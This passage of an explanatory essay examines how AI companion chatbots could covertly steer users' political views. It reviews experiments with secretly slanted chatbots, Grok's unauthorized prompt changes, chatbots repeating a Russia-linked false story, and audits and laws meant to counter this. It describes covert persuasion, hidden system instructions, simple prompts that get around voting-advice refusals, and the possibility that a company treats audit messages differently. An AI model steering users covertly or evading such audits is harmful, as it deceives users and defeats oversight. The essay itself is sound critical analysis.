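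The owner has the most power to steer companions and can hide the steering most easily because companies often change their models for ordinary reasons. If an owner made companions bring up an issue every month and always favor the same side, the average shift in the middle case of the earlier estimate would rise from 0.02 points to about 0.17. In an evenly divided United States, that would add about 0.3 percentage points of support, or 700,000 adults. Using the shift that Kalla measured would halve these figures.

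Outsiders have less control, since they can't choose the chatbot's words and their material may drop out of search results within days. But one planted story can reach several companies' chatbots at once.

Researchers can sometimes find the source of a chatbot's slant by switching off one part of the system. In the October 2026 test on midterm races, Grok mostly named Republicans and GPT mostly named Democrats. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that when the researchers tried 30 races without web search, GPT still named the Democrat in 24. Grok refused to choose in 27 and named the Democrat in the other three. GPT's lean therefore seems to come mostly from its training, and Grok's from what it searches for and finds. With search on, 39% of Grok's answers pointed to a conservative Christian voter guide.

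The headline shares from that test leave out refusals and minor candidates, as *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) explains. When all 1,437 of Grok's answers are counted, its share for Republicans falls from 92% to 66%. Finding where a slant enters doesn't establish that anyone put it there. The voter guide may simply be one of the few pages that cover obscure races.

### Whether users notice

Fisher and colleagues tested how well people spot a slanted chatbot. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly assigned each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers created the slant by adding hidden text to each message. Participants knew they would talk with an AI, but the researchers didn't mention bias.

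In one task, participants gave their opinions on little-known subjects, such as multifamily housing, before and after asking the chatbot about them. In the other, they played a mayor dividing spare funds among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

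The slanted versions used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but framed the choices differently. The conservative version talked more about safety, for example, while the liberal one talked about a more equitable society.

Afterward, 54% of the people who had talked with a slanted version said it was probably or definitely biased, close to the half expected if everyone had guessed yes or no at random. The views of those who noticed the bias shifted about as much as the views of those who didn't. This is weak evidence that noticing gives no protection, because only about 100 people noticed. Some may also have noticed because their conversation was especially one-sided, and the stronger slant could have canceled out any benefit of noticing.

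Knowing about AI may have protected people a little. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people do changed their views less than other Democrats on topics that conservatives usually support. The signs of protection were weaker or absent in the other comparisons, and with so many of them, one clear result could be chance. People who know about AI may also differ in other ways, such as education. Fisher and colleagues recommend teaching users about AI but didn't test this. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* gives that idea more direct support.

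*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied moral judgments rather than political ones. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

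The persuasive chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, high ratings averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 right after it and 6.8 at the follow-up, a total drop of about 8 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Low ratings rose by the equivalent of about 19 points, but only 26 people had any. The changes looked larger after two weeks than right after the conversation, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

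Part of the change could be the same drift toward milder answers that complicates the roommate research, because this chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle. The comparison chatbot doesn't fully rule this out, because ratings of the acts it discussed averaged 5.4, and high and low ratings could both have moved toward the middle without changing that average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out, but a larger experiment that also pushed some ratings away from the middle would be more convincing.

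Participants liked both chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing, so Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to persuade them. This is indirect evidence, since someone can notice such an attempt and still enjoy the conversation. Both experiments suggest that people often miss a hidden aim, but neither resembles months with a companion. Kalla's experiment comes closer, and its covert chatbot had very little effect.

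### Why companions might suit propaganda

*AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy*, an essay on the international relations website E-IR, argues that states could use companions for a new kind of propaganda. People tell a companion about their fears and family troubles, come to trust its advice, and then ask it about the news. A Russian-made companion could offer mental health support while gently describing the war in Ukraine as a defense against NATO. Opponents can answer propaganda on social media because it is public, but journalists, officials and academics can't see what a companion tells a user in private.

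Exposing such a campaign might not end it. According to the essay, people whose companion helped them through a divorce may refuse to believe that it serves a foreign state. Similarly, Knox and colleagues list companions' tendency to make users feel protective of them as a potentially harmful trait. Both works are largely speculative, and the essay's examples of propaganda are hypothetical.

*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes a problem in which people trust an AI that seems supportive while it pursues goals at odds with theirs. It lists political propaganda as one form of this problem, alongside covert advertising, behavioral nudging and surveillance. A company that had learned to work a mattress brand into a conversation about poor sleep could use the same tools to work a policy into a conversation about rent.

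The claim about privacy is the most convincing part of this argument. The claim about emotion has less support, because the experiments gave little reason to think that warmth makes an argument more persuasive. CPD Blog's *AI Companions* goes too far when it describes the companion and its user as a sealed system that outside information can't enter, because most users also have friends, news sites and other apps.

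E-IR's essay also argues that such a campaign would be cheap, because companion apps can run on existing models such as ChatGPT's. But the company that supplies the model could notice the operation and close the account. A foreign app would also have to attract users, most of whom already confide in ChatGPT or Gemini. The argument therefore applies better to the owner of a popular chatbot, who already has users and their trust, than to a foreign state.

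### What has happened so far

The clearest cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, its system prompt briefly included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. On May 14, Grok began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated posts. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed unauthorized changes both times. According to a company statement quoted by IT-Online, the May change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made that change bypassed xAI's review process.

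The May change was deliberate but clumsy, and people noticed it quickly because Grok was posting in public and off topic. An instruction to blame building rules whenever a user mentions rent in a private chat would be much harder to notice.

Some behavior that looks deliberate may be unintended. In July 2025, the AI researcher Simon Willison found that Grok sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) treated this as propaganda. Willison suspected that nobody had intended it, and that the model had connected its owner's opinions with the answer it was supposed to give. He could see the searches because the app displayed them, but users would have seen only the answer if the app had hidden them.

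Material from outsiders has also reached chatbots. On October 20, 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it on its first day. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the claim by the next morning. A new accusation spreads easily this way because no reliable source has examined it yet. It isn't clear whether the group was targeting chatbots, which may have picked up a story meant for social media.

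Most known covert operations that involve AI use it to write propaganda, which they then spread by other means. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that produced social media comments blaming data centers for higher electricity prices. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers Russian and Iranian operations that used sham journalists and a sham think tank. Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026) reports that Malaysia asked Anthropic in November 2026 about the alleged use of its AI in an operation aimed at Malaysian voters. DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it remains uncertain whether such campaigns change public opinion.

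None of these operations worked through a companion app. CPD Blog warns about the danger but says that the use of companions for disinformation "has yet to take form". The nearest thing to a covert campaign through a chatbot's private conversations is Kalla's research experiment. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a careful campaign in private conversations would leave little for outsiders to find. But an app's owner would probably need several employees to help, and any of them could expose the campaign.

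### Telling users more

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to prevent political steering. The tenant already knows that her chatbot is an AI, but she doesn't know whether someone wants it to change her mind about housing.

Warning the tenant about the bias might not protect her either. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even though the researchers had warned them about the bias. If she learns that her chatbot favors builders, she still has to find the facts it left out, such as what else raises rents.

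Disclosure can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make a companion less persuasive. If a label names the sponsor, users can switch to another app and critics can ask why the sponsor paid. The influence might still be considerable, but it would no longer be hidden. A general notice that "answers may be biased" would be much less useful, because it names nobody and would apply equally to every reply.

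Companies can also publish their chatbots' instructions, as xAI began doing for Grok after the incident in May 2025. But Begeek reports that the midterm test's researchers found about 1,240 extra tokens (words or parts of words) in a request to Grok through its developer interface, which they could neither see nor remove. The hidden text may only have been instructions for using Grok's search tool. Publishing instructions builds trust only if outsiders can check that the company uses the published version, and even then they would not show a slant that comes from training.

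### Testing real accounts

Outside audits can find a slant whether or not anyone admits to it. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested the default consumer models of six developers with ordinary questions about how to vote and questions based on disputed claims, and compared answers in English and Spanish. This kind of test can reveal errors and poor sources that many users would encounter, but not what a chatbot tells someone after a year of storing details about their troubles.

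The Center for Information Technology Policy tested people's own accounts because, its researchers argue, audits through a developer interface miss the app's standing instructions, its tools and above all its memory. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide anything personal. The audit found a small tilt toward each user's own party, which a test with new accounts would have missed.

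Even this audit used openly political questions, so it would have missed a hidden instruction that took effect only when someone complained about rent. Auditors could instead have volunteers send the tenant's complaint from hundreds of accounts every week. If all the replies began to blame building rules on the same day, the likely cause would be an update. If only the replies in competitive states changed, that would suggest deliberate targeting. The volunteers would have to vary their wording and timing, because a company might recognize the test messages and treat them differently.

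E-IR's essay proposes more ambitious software that would watch for sudden changes in companions' tone and alert government agencies. It would be meant to protect people from manipulation, but depending on how it worked, it could expose the private conversations of millions of people to the state. Audits with volunteers are slower, but only the volunteers have to share their conversations.

An audit can show that answers changed, but usually not why. Finding out would require access to a company's internal records, which outside researchers rarely have.

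### What company rules can stop

When OpenAI announced plans for ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that they would not influence the chatbot's answers or appear near political topics. OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models to treat both political sides evenly, and OpenAI has closed accounts it linked to covert operations. These measures address influence from advertisers, accidental slants in the models and manipulation by some outsiders.

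Such rules don't always work. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to tell the midterm test's researchers whom to vote for, but Tapan Parikh, a Cornell professor who worked on the test, told reporters that simple prompts got around the refusals. In September 2026, Google and Microsoft announced safeguards for the midterms, but a month later their chatbots repeated the false story about Talarico.

A companion could spend the summer explaining every rent increase from one party's point of view and still follow a rule against giving voting advice in October. The owner can also rewrite any company rule, or make an exception to it, without telling anyone.

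### What the law covers

**The European Union's** AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

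A companion that used false threats to frighten someone into giving her savings to a political party would meet these conditions, but a true but selective remark that moved her opinion of rent control by a point hardly would. Any harm from such remarks is to public debate and appears only when many small effects add up. Separate EU rules on political advertising, in full effect since October 2025, require labels that identify the sponsor. They would most clearly apply if a party paid for favorable remarks.

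California has regulated companion chatbots since January 2026, when SB 243 took effect. The law requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for users at risk of suicide. It defines a companion by what the system can do, such as meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots too.

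A second California law takes effect in January 2027, and most of its duties start that July. Operators that allow children will have to assess the risks of new chatbots and turn off lasting memory for children by default. The risks they must assess include severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination, but not political influence.

The new law still matters for politics because it also requires independent child safety audits. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) says no other American law requires such audits for companion chatbots. Auditors who learn to examine companions for risks to children could later examine them for hidden sponsors, if a law gave them that task. Turning off memory would also make it harder for a companion to tailor political remarks to what a child had told it.

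China shows how a government can regulate manipulation and steer political content at the same time. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI. These would ban emotional traps and other ways of manipulating users into unreasonable decisions, and require training data to fit the same official values. A companion could follow all these rules and still give every user the government's view. The rules are public, so this steering isn't entirely hidden, but users may not know which answers the rules have shaped.

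### The free-speech objection

A newspaper may legally favor one party, and a company may likewise want to sell an openly partisan companion. People also have an interest in hearing views that officials consider slanted. A government that could punish AI companies for political bias would have to decide what counts as an unbiased answer about, say, rent control, and it could decide in its own favor. In a 2024 case about social media, the US Supreme Court wrote that states may not interfere with private speech to achieve their own idea of ideological balance.

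This worry also applies to democracies. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order covers only federal purchases, but companies that want the government's business have a reason to adjust the model everyone else uses.

American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI. Even if they are protected, the free-speech objection is weaker against some remedies than others. A law forbidding companions to blame landlords would restrict an opinion, while a law requiring the tenant's companion to tell her who paid for its remark would not, although companies could still challenge it as compelled speech. Voluntary audits restrict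 nobody's speech, and they can reveal a slant that nobody paid for.
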